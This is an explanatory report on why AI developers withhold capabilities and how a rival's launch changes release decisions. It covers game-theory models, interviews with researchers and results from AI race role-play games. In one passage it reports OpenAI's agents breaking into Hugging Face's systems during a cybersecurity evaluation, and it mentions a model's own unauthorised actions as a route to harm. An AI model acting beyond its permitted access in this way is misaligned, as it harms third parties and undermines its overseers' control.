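# What happens to withheld AI capabilities when a rival launches

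## What it means to withhold an AI capability

An AI developer withholds a capability when it chooses not to offer the public something that one of its models can do. The practice is ordinary. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months training a large model, test it, use it for their own software and research, and then decide who else may use it and on what terms. Sometimes they decide not to release it at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models at both companies far more powerful than the public ones, and a dispute over whether to keep future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use only.

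A company that is holding a model back may have less reason to wait once a rival launches something comparable. If the company then releases its model, it may be hard to tell from outside whether the rival's launch prompted the release or the company was about to release it anyway.

### From training to general release

A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Next, the developer evaluates the model. Internal deployment begins when staff start using the model for real work. A restricted release gives access to selected outsiders, such as vetted security teams. A general release gives access to any customer through an app, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the model's trained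 parameters). In a staged release, the developer plans in advance to widen access step by step.

A developer can hold a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, and had the model available internally for six months before the launch, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). This delay is one measure of the deployment gap, the distance between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. The other measure is the difference in ability, which can grow even when the delay stays the same if research speeds up. Redwood Research thinks competition has made companies quicker to release what they have finished, while Mills's sources describe a very large gap in ability. Both may be right, since the first claim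 is about delay and the second is about ability.

A developer can withhold a capability at any stage from training to release. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain runs for future versions of its next model, Astra, for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). One of the models in the break-in never had a public name, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic has an experimental system, Model 1, that it does not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic uses a stronger system, Model 2, heavily inside the company but has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no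 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer can also restrict a model it already uses internally. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Staff and customers may also get different versions of a model after its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system read private code or launch training runs. So a developer can make a model generally available and still withhold a good part of what it can do.

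### Forms of withholding

Unannounced models are the hardest form of withholding to study, because outsiders learn of them late or never. Stix and colleagues note that an Anthropic employee told a journalist the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and by Redwood Research's count the company kept it secret for ten months.

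When a developer announces a model but does not release it, the public knows about the capability but cannot use it. Astra was in this position in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Sometimes a developer reveals a capability by presenting a result. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased research version of Claude. Rivals can learn a lot from such a demonstration before there is a product to compete with.

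Developers often pair a restricted release with a weakened public version. In June 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to everyone, but with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has kept this split. Under the terms in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Whether Anthropic has "released" the model therefore depends on which capability is being considered.

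A developer can also switch off a whole function, rather than make the model worse on certain topics. Stix and colleagues mention limits on running code, accessing the internet and keeping a persistent memory. If the function already works and only a setting blocks it, the developer can turn it on very quickly, which makes this a natural way to respond to a rival.

### Reasons for waiting

The reason developers most readily give for withholding a capability is the risk of misuse. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release after tests indicated that the model, if suitably equipped, could find new security flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction.

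Reputation and existing revenue are harder to separate as reasons for withholding a capability. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would damage trust in the company. Google also earned most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers directly gives people less reason to look at those results. Google is the standard example of a company with revenue to protect, but having that incentive doesn't prove that Google acted on it, and companies seldom say that they withheld a capability to protect revenue.

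Companies tend to ration models that are expensive to run. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* that subscribers could use Fable 5 without spending usage credits only until 22 June, thirteen days after launch. The limit may reflect the model's running cost, but it could also have been an ordinary introductory offer.

Competitors can also use a released model, and can train their own models on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one of the reasons. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to reach human-level general AI stands to take the whole market, the leader has reason to deny rivals any use of its best model, including as a tool in their own research.

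A developer can also keep a model for private use. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 for coding, for agentic work (long tasks done with little supervision) and for generating data. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its lead on a general index of capability was only 1.5 points. Mowshowitz estimates that this equals about a month of progress, but suspects that this understates the lead. The pattern fits a model that Anthropic built for internal work. Mowshowitz also allows for other explanations, including that the model is dangerous or that Anthropic worries about accelerating other developers. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. More than one of these explanations could be true.

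### The dispute over "internal deployment"

Researchers disagree about whether "internal deployment" should cover only models that the public cannot use. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper do the same. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) likewise applies the phrase to a provider that uses a system internally instead of releasing it.

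Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusivity condition. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's AI research, development or infrastructure, such as engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and safety research. They argue that most of the dangers do not depend on who else has the model. A flawed model that writes the training code for its successor can do the same damage whether or not the public can also chat with it. They propose the term "unreleased models" for models that only the developer can use.

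The choice of definition matters for Mythos 5, which Anthropic's staff and selected outsiders both use heavily. Under the exclusive definition, it is not internally deployed because outsiders use it too, which seems odd for a model that does so much of the company's work. Model 2 counts as internally deployed under either definition. Model 1 is unreleased, but it may not be deployed in any sense if hardly anyone works with it.

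One argument for the exclusive definition is visibility, which Kwon and Casper care about. A public product generates user reports, press coverage and outside research, while a private one generates none of these. Stix and colleagues' use of the word "system" also offers a partial reply to Charnock and colleagues, because it covers the surrounding setup as well as the trained model. A version without safeguards that only staff can reach might then count as an exclusive system, even when the public has the same underlying model. But this reply makes the definition depend on what one counts as a separate system.

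The broader meaning of "internal deployment", any use for real work inside the company, is more convenient for studying rivals' launches. "Withheld" can then be reserved for capabilities the public cannot get. A competitor's launch may change whether a capability is withheld without changing how the company uses it internally.

### How a rival's launch reaches an incumbent

Call a developer that already holds a comparable capability the incumbent. A rival's launch can act on it in three ways.

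A rival's launch can prove that a capability is feasible and that people want it. An incumbent with a working model needs little persuading about feasibility, so it learns mostly about demand, which it can fail to recognize even after having the technology for months. For example, Redwood Research recalls that ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised everyone, including people inside AI companies.

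Before a rival launches, waiting only delays some of the incumbent's income. After the launch, waiting can also lose it customers, as users get used to the rival's product and businesses build on its interface. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. With costs like these, a leader can serve a large market cheaply, which may leave few customers for whoever launches second.

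Finally, the launch can lower marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what other available tools already make possible. If the rival's product alone leads to expected harm *R*, and both products together lead to *B*, the marginal risk of the incumbent's release is *B* − *R*. This difference may be close to zero if anyone who wants to misuse the capability can already do so with the rival's product.

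It can stay well above zero in several ways. The rival may restrict access, or its safeguards may block requests that the incumbent's would allow. The rival may also withdraw the product later, which is possible with a hosted service but not with an open-weight model, whose parameters people have already downloaded. The argument also covers only misuse. OpenAI's account of Astra treats unauthorised actions by the model itself as a separate route to harm, and a second unreliable model would add its own failures rather than replace the first model's. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may similarly cite competitors' weaker internal governance to justify leaving its own as it is.

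The effect of a rival's launch therefore depends on why the incumbent was waiting. A company that feared blame for releasing first has less reason to wait once a rival has released. So does a company that was protecting revenue the rival is now taking. But the launch doesn't relieve a shortage of computing power, and a company loses little by keeping a model private if the model is useful in its own research, as Model 2 appears to be.

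### Testing whether the launch caused the release

A release that follows a rival's launch is not thereby a response to it. Five questions help to tell the difference.

1. Did the incumbent already have the capability? If not, it was catching up, and there was nothing withheld to release. The evidence needs to predate the launch, and a prototype that only its builders could operate counts for less than a model in daily internal use.

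2. Did plans change after the launch? A new date, a reassigned team or a cancelled review is far better evidence than the order of two announcements. It is also scarce. As Kwon and Casper observe, information about internal systems comes out only when companies choose to disclose it, and disclosure rules for such systems are still young.

3. Do documents or participants name the rival? Written policies are one place to look: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Testimony can mislead in both directions, since a company may prefer to credit its own readiness, or may find a competitor a convenient excuse.

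4. Were safeguards lowered, or merely finished? OpenAI reported before Astra's release that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like finishing, at least by the company's own measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 contains some of each. The company had reduced the number of harmless requests that its filters blocked by mistake, which is an improvement in accuracy, but it had also decided to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which is a change in what it permits. Neither change shows that a rival was the cause.

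5. Would the release have come anyway? This is the hardest to answer, because frequent releases produce coincidences. Anthropic brought out Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A competitor launching on a day picked at random between the first and last of those dates would have seen a new Fable follow, on average, about five and a half weeks later, with no influence at all. A launch can also bring a planned release forward by a few weeks, in which case it caused the timing and not the decision.

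## What game theory predicts when one developer launches

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Releasing a withheld capability is such a choice, because the developer's profit and the harm it adds both depend on what rivals do. Economists and AI researchers have built several small models relevant to this decision, and they give different predictions about when a developer stops withholding. In some, an incumbent waits until a rival launches and then releases. In others, the prospect of a launch hurries the first release, and the launch itself changes little for developers still waiting.

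### One launch is enough

A dangerous capability reaches the public as soon as one of the developers that have it launches it. If each of *n* developers launches independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1, that is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten, even though each developer is 90% likely to withhold the capability.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. In its model, each agent wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, but estimates the benefit with some random error. One agent is enough to act, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average. The chance that an agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one is *p*. If the true value of acting is −1 and the errors follow a normal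 distribution with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half.

Agents can correct for this without communicating. Each asks what the action is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined, because the agent's own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work through an example in which the possible values also follow a normal distribution, centred on zero. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

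The correction no longer applies once a rival has launched, because the incumbent can't suppose that everyone else declined. Only the first action counts in this model, so the incumbent's choice then has no effect. The curse therefore explains why restraint ends sooner when more developers hold a capability, but it doesn't predict whether the others will follow.

The assumption of independent errors probably makes the problem look worse than it is. AI developers hire from the same small pool of researchers and run similar tests, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If their judgments matched perfectly, the chance of a launch would stay at 10% however many developers there were. Leaving out self-interest makes the problem look smaller, because developers also launch to make money.

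*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects to calling this a curse. It builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that older societies had plenty of other pressures against acting alone. For AI releases, the objection seems right about capabilities that do more good than harm. The same formula applies to harmful and beneficial launches, so having several developers makes it unlikely that excessive caution keeps a beneficial capability from everyone.

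### Why an incumbent waits and then stops waiting

A company with a profitable product gains less from a new one than a newcomer would, because some of the new sales replace sales it already had. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, traces this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist's existing profits weaken its incentive to innovate. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect.

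Suppose an incumbent earns 100 while withholding a capability and would earn 110 by releasing it. It puts the expected harm from release at 20 in the same units, counting lawsuits, lost reputation and any other harm its managers want to avoid for its own sake. Releasing would leave it 10 worse off, so it waits. Then a rival launches something comparable and takes many of its customers. The incumbent now earns 60 if it withholds and 90 if it releases. The expected harm is still 20, so releasing leaves it 10 better off.

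| Situation | Profit if it holds | Profit if it releases | Expected harm | Net effect of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has launched | 100 | 110 | 20 | −10 |
| A rival has launched | 60 | 90 | 20 | +10 |
| A rival has launched, and marginal risk has fallen | 60 | 90 | 5 | +25 |
| A rival has launched, and its customers won't switch back | 60 | 65 | 20 | −15 |

The capability is no safer in the second row than in the first. The incumbent releases it because doing so leaves it with 70 after counting the harm, compared with 60 if it keeps waiting, though both are less than the 100 it had before anyone launched. In this example, a rival's launch moves the incumbent from waiting to releasing for any expected harm between 10 and 30. Below 10, the incumbent would have released without a rival. Above 30, it would keep waiting even after the launch, unless marginal risk fell too.

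The third row adds that fall, from 20 to 5, which makes the case for release much stronger. An outside observer couldn't tell the second row from the third. A company that says its release adds little risk may be right and still have been willing to release without that argument.

The prediction reverses in the last row. Shapiro argues that innovation depends on contestability, the extent to which a better product can win or protect profitable sales. If the rival's customers won't switch, a late release earns little, and the incumbent may as well keep the capability to itself. A rival's launch therefore weakens restraint most where customers switch easily.

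Customers appear to switch easily in at least one part of the AI market. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. In the twelve weeks after a rival released a comparable version, an incumbent version's share of usage fell by about 57%, or 0.84 in logarithms. One rival can't be responsible for the whole fall, because comparable releases arrived more than once every two weeks and shares were already falling by about 0.05 a week in logarithms before each one, which would account for 0.6 of the 0.84 over twelve weeks. The 57% is also a fall in market share, not profit. The whole market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned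 only 8% less than it had near the start. A drop like that from 100 to 60 is therefore better understood as a loss compared with what the incumbent would have earned without the rival's launch.

Arrow's argument was about whether to invent something, whereas an AI developer with a withheld capability has already paid for the invention. He was also considering inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse for a new product: a monopolist that would sell both the old version and a better new one can have more reason to innovate than a firm whose rival sells the old version. Arrow's monopolist is also secure from rivals, whereas an AI company that expects one next month can't count on keeping its 100, which may be reason enough to release early.

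### When holding depends on trust

Two developers with the same capability may both prefer that neither releases it. Whether that preference keeps them both waiting depends on what each would get by launching alone. Suppose one developer's payoffs, with harm already counted, are as follows.

| | Rival holds | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 4 | 0 |
| Developer launches | 3 | 2 |

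Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the rival holds, the developer does better by holding (4 against 3). If the rival launches, the developer does better by launching (2 against 0). The better choice therefore depends on how likely the developer thinks the rival is to hold. If that probability is *q*, the average payoff is 4*q* from holding and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from launching. Holding is better only if *q* is greater than 2/3.

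If any one of several rivals launches, a developer that holds loses the market, so *q* becomes the probability that *all* the rivals hold. If each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Holding then has an expected payoff of 2.62 and launching 2.66, so even a developer that would rather hold should launch. With three such rivals the chance is 73%, and the developer should hold. The unilateralist's curse rests on the same arithmetic, but here the fear that a rival will launch also becomes a motive for launching.

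If the payoff for launching alone rises from 3 to 5, launching beats holding when the rival holds (5 against 4), and it still beats holding when the rival launches. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by launching whatever the other does, but both would prefer both holding to both launching. No value of *q* makes holding worthwhile. Even a guarantee that every rival will hold doesn't help, because the developer can then get 5 by launching. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) describes companies' adherence to ethical principles for AI as this kind of dilemma and uses evolutionary simulations to look for ways to make cooperation more common.

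In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a rival's launch is to launch, which gives a payoff of 2 instead of 0 for holding. An outsider who sees one release follow another can't tell which game the companies were playing. The difference matters for prevention because conditional commitments, in which each developer promises to hold as long as the others do, can work in the assurance game if the developers believe them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would break such a promise unless it faced a penalty for doing so.

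*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and they correspond closely to the numbers in the game. High trust means a high *q*. The other four concern the payoffs: a larger shared gain from cooperating (4 up to 5), less exposure to loss when others don't cooperate (0 up to 1), a smaller advantage from defecting (3 down to 2), and a larger shared loss if everyone defects (2 down to 1). With the assurance payoffs above, any one of these changes lowers the required *q* from 2/3 to 1/2. Four rivals who are each 90% likely to cooperate would then be comfortably enough. So a fairly small change in what the companies stand to gain or lose could help cooperation as much as a large increase in trust.

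Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage in moving first, but acknowledge that there may be none. The two-by-two game also assumes that each company chooses once, at the same time as the other, and either launches fully or holds, with no restricted release in between. Companies that meet repeatedly could punish a launch later, which might keep them holding even with a payoff of 5. The payoffs include harm to the public only as far as the companies care about it, so an outcome both companies prefer may not be best for anyone else.

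### Racing to be first

Developers can choose when to launch as well as whether to, which gives each a reason to launch slightly before the other. Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) analyses such a contest between firms adopting a new technology. Hoppe's survey of this literature, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), goes through the argument step by step.

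Adopting the technology gets cheaper over time, which gives firms a reason to wait. For an AI developer, the price of computing power might fall, or the amount of safety work left to do might shrink. But firms also have a reason to hurry, because the first to launch earns extra profit until another joins it. Suppose the best date for a first launch, given both considerations, is December. If one firm plans to launch then, its rival can take the extra profit by launching in November. The first firm would then do better to launch in October. They keep undercutting each other until one launches in, say, August, when launching is so expensive that going first is worth no more than going second.

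The undercutting happens because neither firm can commit to a date. In an older version of the model, where both had to commit to their dates at the start, the first mover kept its advantage.

After the August launch, the other firm can wait to adopt until the cost has fallen far enough. So in a pre-emption game, the threat of a rival's launch makes a firm hurry, and the launch itself removes that pressure. The replacement effect predicts nearly the opposite, because the two models make different assumptions about whether a firm gains more by going first or second. In the version of the pre-emption game that Hoppe describes, adoption adds more to the first firm's profit than to the second's. In the replacement example, releasing added 10 for an incumbent that went first and 30 for one that went second. Which model suits a particular AI company depends on which of those gains is larger for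 it, and that could easily differ between a company with a large existing business and one without.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if going first brings only a small gain, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date, which is better for both than racing. Their result that the race uses up the first mover's whole advantage holds for two firms but not in general for more. Hoppe reports that uncertainty about what a rival can do tends to slow the first adoption, so secrecy about capabilities may delay the first launch.

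The race can turn into a waiting game, in which each firm would like another to go first. Hoppe shows that this happens if the first adoption reveals whether the technology is any good and the odds of success are low enough. A developer worried about how the public will react to a new kind of product is in a similar position, since a rival that launches first takes the risk and lets the developer see the reaction. Hoppe also cites research on 50 markets in which later entrants were on average more successful and nearly half of the pioneers failed.

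Zhang and colleagues modeled AI releases as a race between two equal developers facing a research frontier that keeps advancing. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a version at the frontier or lets its current version age, so between releases both could sell a better model than they do. In this game the developers take turns, and one's launch prompts the other's release, though never in the same month. If a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases a month or two after its rival. If it costs 4% to 6%, the delay is five or six months. At costs between 1% and 3%, the game has no stable solution of this kind, because each developer's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's.

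The race model does not account for harm. Zhang and colleagues find that a planner maximizing the sum of the companies' profits and their customers' gains would release more often than the two competitors do. If releases also hurt people outside the market, the best release rate could be lower than the planner's, but the model does not show by how much.

### What rivals know about each other

Secrecy can make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0,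 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1, *µ* = 2, and neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but the gain would at most offset the added risk of disaster in a race it already had an even chance of winning.

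If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. Weak teams now know they are weak and reduce safety to compensate. Each team sets its safety at half its capability, so the winner is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk rises to 42%. The stronger team always wins, but it chooses a safety level only as high as its lead. With a lead of 0.1, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, because any more would make it worthwhile for the second team to take the risks needed to overtake it. So two strong teams are now dangerous whenever their capabilities are close.

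A launch gives rivals this kind of information, which can make a particular race safer or riskier. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 1.6 and, knowing only its own capability, chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a launch then reveals that its rival is at 1.5, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1. If the rival is at 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 1. Full information raises the risk on average across all possible pairs of teams, but a disappointing launch by a rival should make the leader more careful.

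Having no information about any team's capabilities is always safest, but the order of the other two cases varies. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity (*e*) and *µ* are both low. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Adding teams usually increases the risk. In the earlier example, going from two teams to five raises the risk with no information from zero to 60%.

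Applying this model to withheld capabilities means treating launching first as winning, which is only roughly accurate. The race in the model happens once, whereas AI companies launch new systems every few months and the loser of one round competes in the next. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies would still want to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. Armstrong and colleagues also treat safety purely as a handicap, but a company whose customers pay extra for a reliable system would have a reason to be careful that the teams in the model lack.

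### A head start for defenders

In the game-theory models so far, a capability is either withheld or public. A developer whose AI model can find security flaws can also give it to defenders first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long such a restricted release should last. Anthropic ran one in 2026, Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model.

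The game's players are an AI lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first and commits to a window of *W* week-long rounds in which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is a public release. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides for all 48 rounds.

The defender and the adversary then race to patch or exploit a small number of software vulnerabilities. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The adversary has to find the flaw and build a working attack, after which it can strike every week, doing less damage as the patch spreads. Once the patch is out, the adversary can also study it to identify the flaw. Each player attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on which AI model the player has.

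Landolt and colleagues estimated those probabilities, which nobody has measured directly, using a panel of five simulated experts. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but had different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The panel read the results of published cybersecurity and programming tests and estimated how often each model would complete each step in a week. The estimate for building an attack rose from 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.26 for Mythos Preview, while the estimate for writing a patch rose only from 0.24 to 0.31.

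A step that succeeds with probability *k* each week takes 1/*k* weeks on average, and adding these averages gives each side's expected time for a single flaw. If both sides have Opus 4.6, the adversary is ready in about 11.7 weeks and the defender ships a patch in about 13.2. If both have Mythos Preview, the times fall to 7.1 and 10.2 weeks, but the adversary's lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to about three. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, it finishes first, shipping its patch in 10.2 weeks while the adversary needs 11.7. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being more capable than their adversaries and hardly at all from the level of capability both sides share.

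The lab weighs the defender's welfare against a penalty of 0.05 for each week it withholds the model from the public. With two vulnerabilities, its best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, this window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. The lab's penalty for the delay is 1.2. Attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.27, about the level in the game when both sides had nothing better than GPT-4o, released in 2024. An embargo does worse because it carries a larger penalty and gives the defender no lead over the attacker.

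The finding that a window helps is much firmer than the 168-day figure. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates within the range of the experts' disagreement, some window was the best choice in 95% of cases for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But with one vulnerability instead of two, the best length falls to 12 rounds. The length also depends on the weekly cost, and a higher cost gives a shorter window. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of 0.05 by trying a range of values and picking one that made the decision interesting, rather than by using data.

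Other simplifications affect how far the result applies to a real lab. Landolt and colleagues assume that the defender can see exactly how far the adversary has got and that none of the selected partners leaks the model. Perhaps most important, they assume that the lab counts the defender's losses in full as its own, which commercial companies may not do. They accept that a lab weighing its private costs could choose a window shorter than the best one for society.

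### Adding a rival to the release game

This game has only one lab, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. A simple extension, which is not among their results, shows how much a second lab could matter.

In the original game, the adversary gets the new capability after *W* rounds. If a rival lab releases an equally capable model to everyone in round *k*, the defender's head start lasts for the smaller of *W* and *k*. For example, if the first lab has planned for 24 one-week rounds and the rival releases in round 10, the head start lasts 70 days instead of 168.

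From that point, both sides have the new capability whatever the first lab does, so waiting achieves nothing. Each further week of waiting still lowers the lab's payoff by 0.05, or 0.7 over the remaining 14 weeks, so its best reply is to release at once. This holds even though the lab cares about the defender's losses as much as its own, so a quick release after a rival's launch doesn't show that a lab cared only about profit all along.

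The chance that a rival will release reduces the protection a lab can expect to provide by withholding a capability. If that chance is 5% each week, a planned window of 24 weeks protects the defender for about 14 weeks on average. A lab that can change its mind has little reason to shorten the window much, since it can drop the plan if the rival releases. A lab that has to commit in advance, as in the original game, would choose a shorter window, because it would have to keep withholding the capability in later weeks, when doing so may protect nobody.

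If both labs choose windows, the shorter one sets the length of the defender's head start, so a lab gains nothing by waiting longer than its rival. But if each lab's payoff rises steadily as the head start grows to 24 rounds, it gains by matching its rival's window up to that length. Any shared window from zero to 24 rounds is then stable, because neither lab would gain by changing its window alone. This is an assurance game, and the labs could get stuck at zero even though both would prefer 24. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if launching first wins enough customers.

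All of this assumes that the rival's model is equally capable and that attackers can use it freely. If it is weaker, or if its safeguards stop most attacks, the adversary catches up only partway and waiting still offers some protection. If the rival also restricts its model to defenders, the window doesn't shrink at all. After a public launch, though, the weekly cost of waiting would probably rise above 0.05 because the first lab would be losing customers, and the lab might release its model for that reason even if waiting still offered some protection.

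## What researchers expect and what simulated races show

In the game-theory models, whether a rival's launch ends a developer's restraint depends on payoffs that outsiders can't observe. People who build AI systems may have a better sense of these payoffs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers what companies would do with a model that could significantly speed up AI research. Other teams have simulated AI races with people or computer programs as the players.

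### What researchers expect companies to keep

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of them clearly addressed the question of release. Ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave answers in between, such as that it would vary by company. The study's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use". That count may be higher because the prediction is weaker, since a company can keep more for itself and still sell a good deal.

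The interviewees named pressures in both directions.

| Pressure to keep the model internal | Interviews | Pressure to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, including the risk of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Customers' specialist uses | 4 |
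| | | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose money by using that computing to serve customers instead. A startup founder thought people overestimate how likely companies are to keep models secret, because companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. A PhD student expected companies to compromise by keeping their largest models to themselves and using them to train cheaper models to sell.

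Field and colleagues did not ask what a rival's launch would change, but the table gives some indication. If a rival sells an equally good research model, a company denies its competitors little by keeping its own private, which weakens the most common reason for secrecy. The company also needs revenue more urgently, though computing power stays just as scarce. Anthropic's handling of Model 2 fits what half of the interviewees expected.

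These predictions concern a hypothetical model and come from a small, non-random sample. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field alone developed the categories of argument, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the interviewees' positions on release. Only 20 gave clear answers, so moving one person to another category changes a result by five percentage points.

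### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people make decisions for governments and companies developing advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, 2019) describes an early version after 30 events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

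Four teams, usually of two or three people, play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. The chart leads to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit to their choices at the same time and can keep them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and a roll usually settles whether the final AI system is safe.

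When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but put most of their own effort into capabilities, then hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research just before deployment. Several teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough for a bad ending. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI.

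In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to delay, but no team ever delayed over imminent safety concerns. The games therefore can't show how a rival's launch affects a developer that is holding back a finished system on safety grounds. Deployment on the final turn also left more cautious teams no chance to respond.

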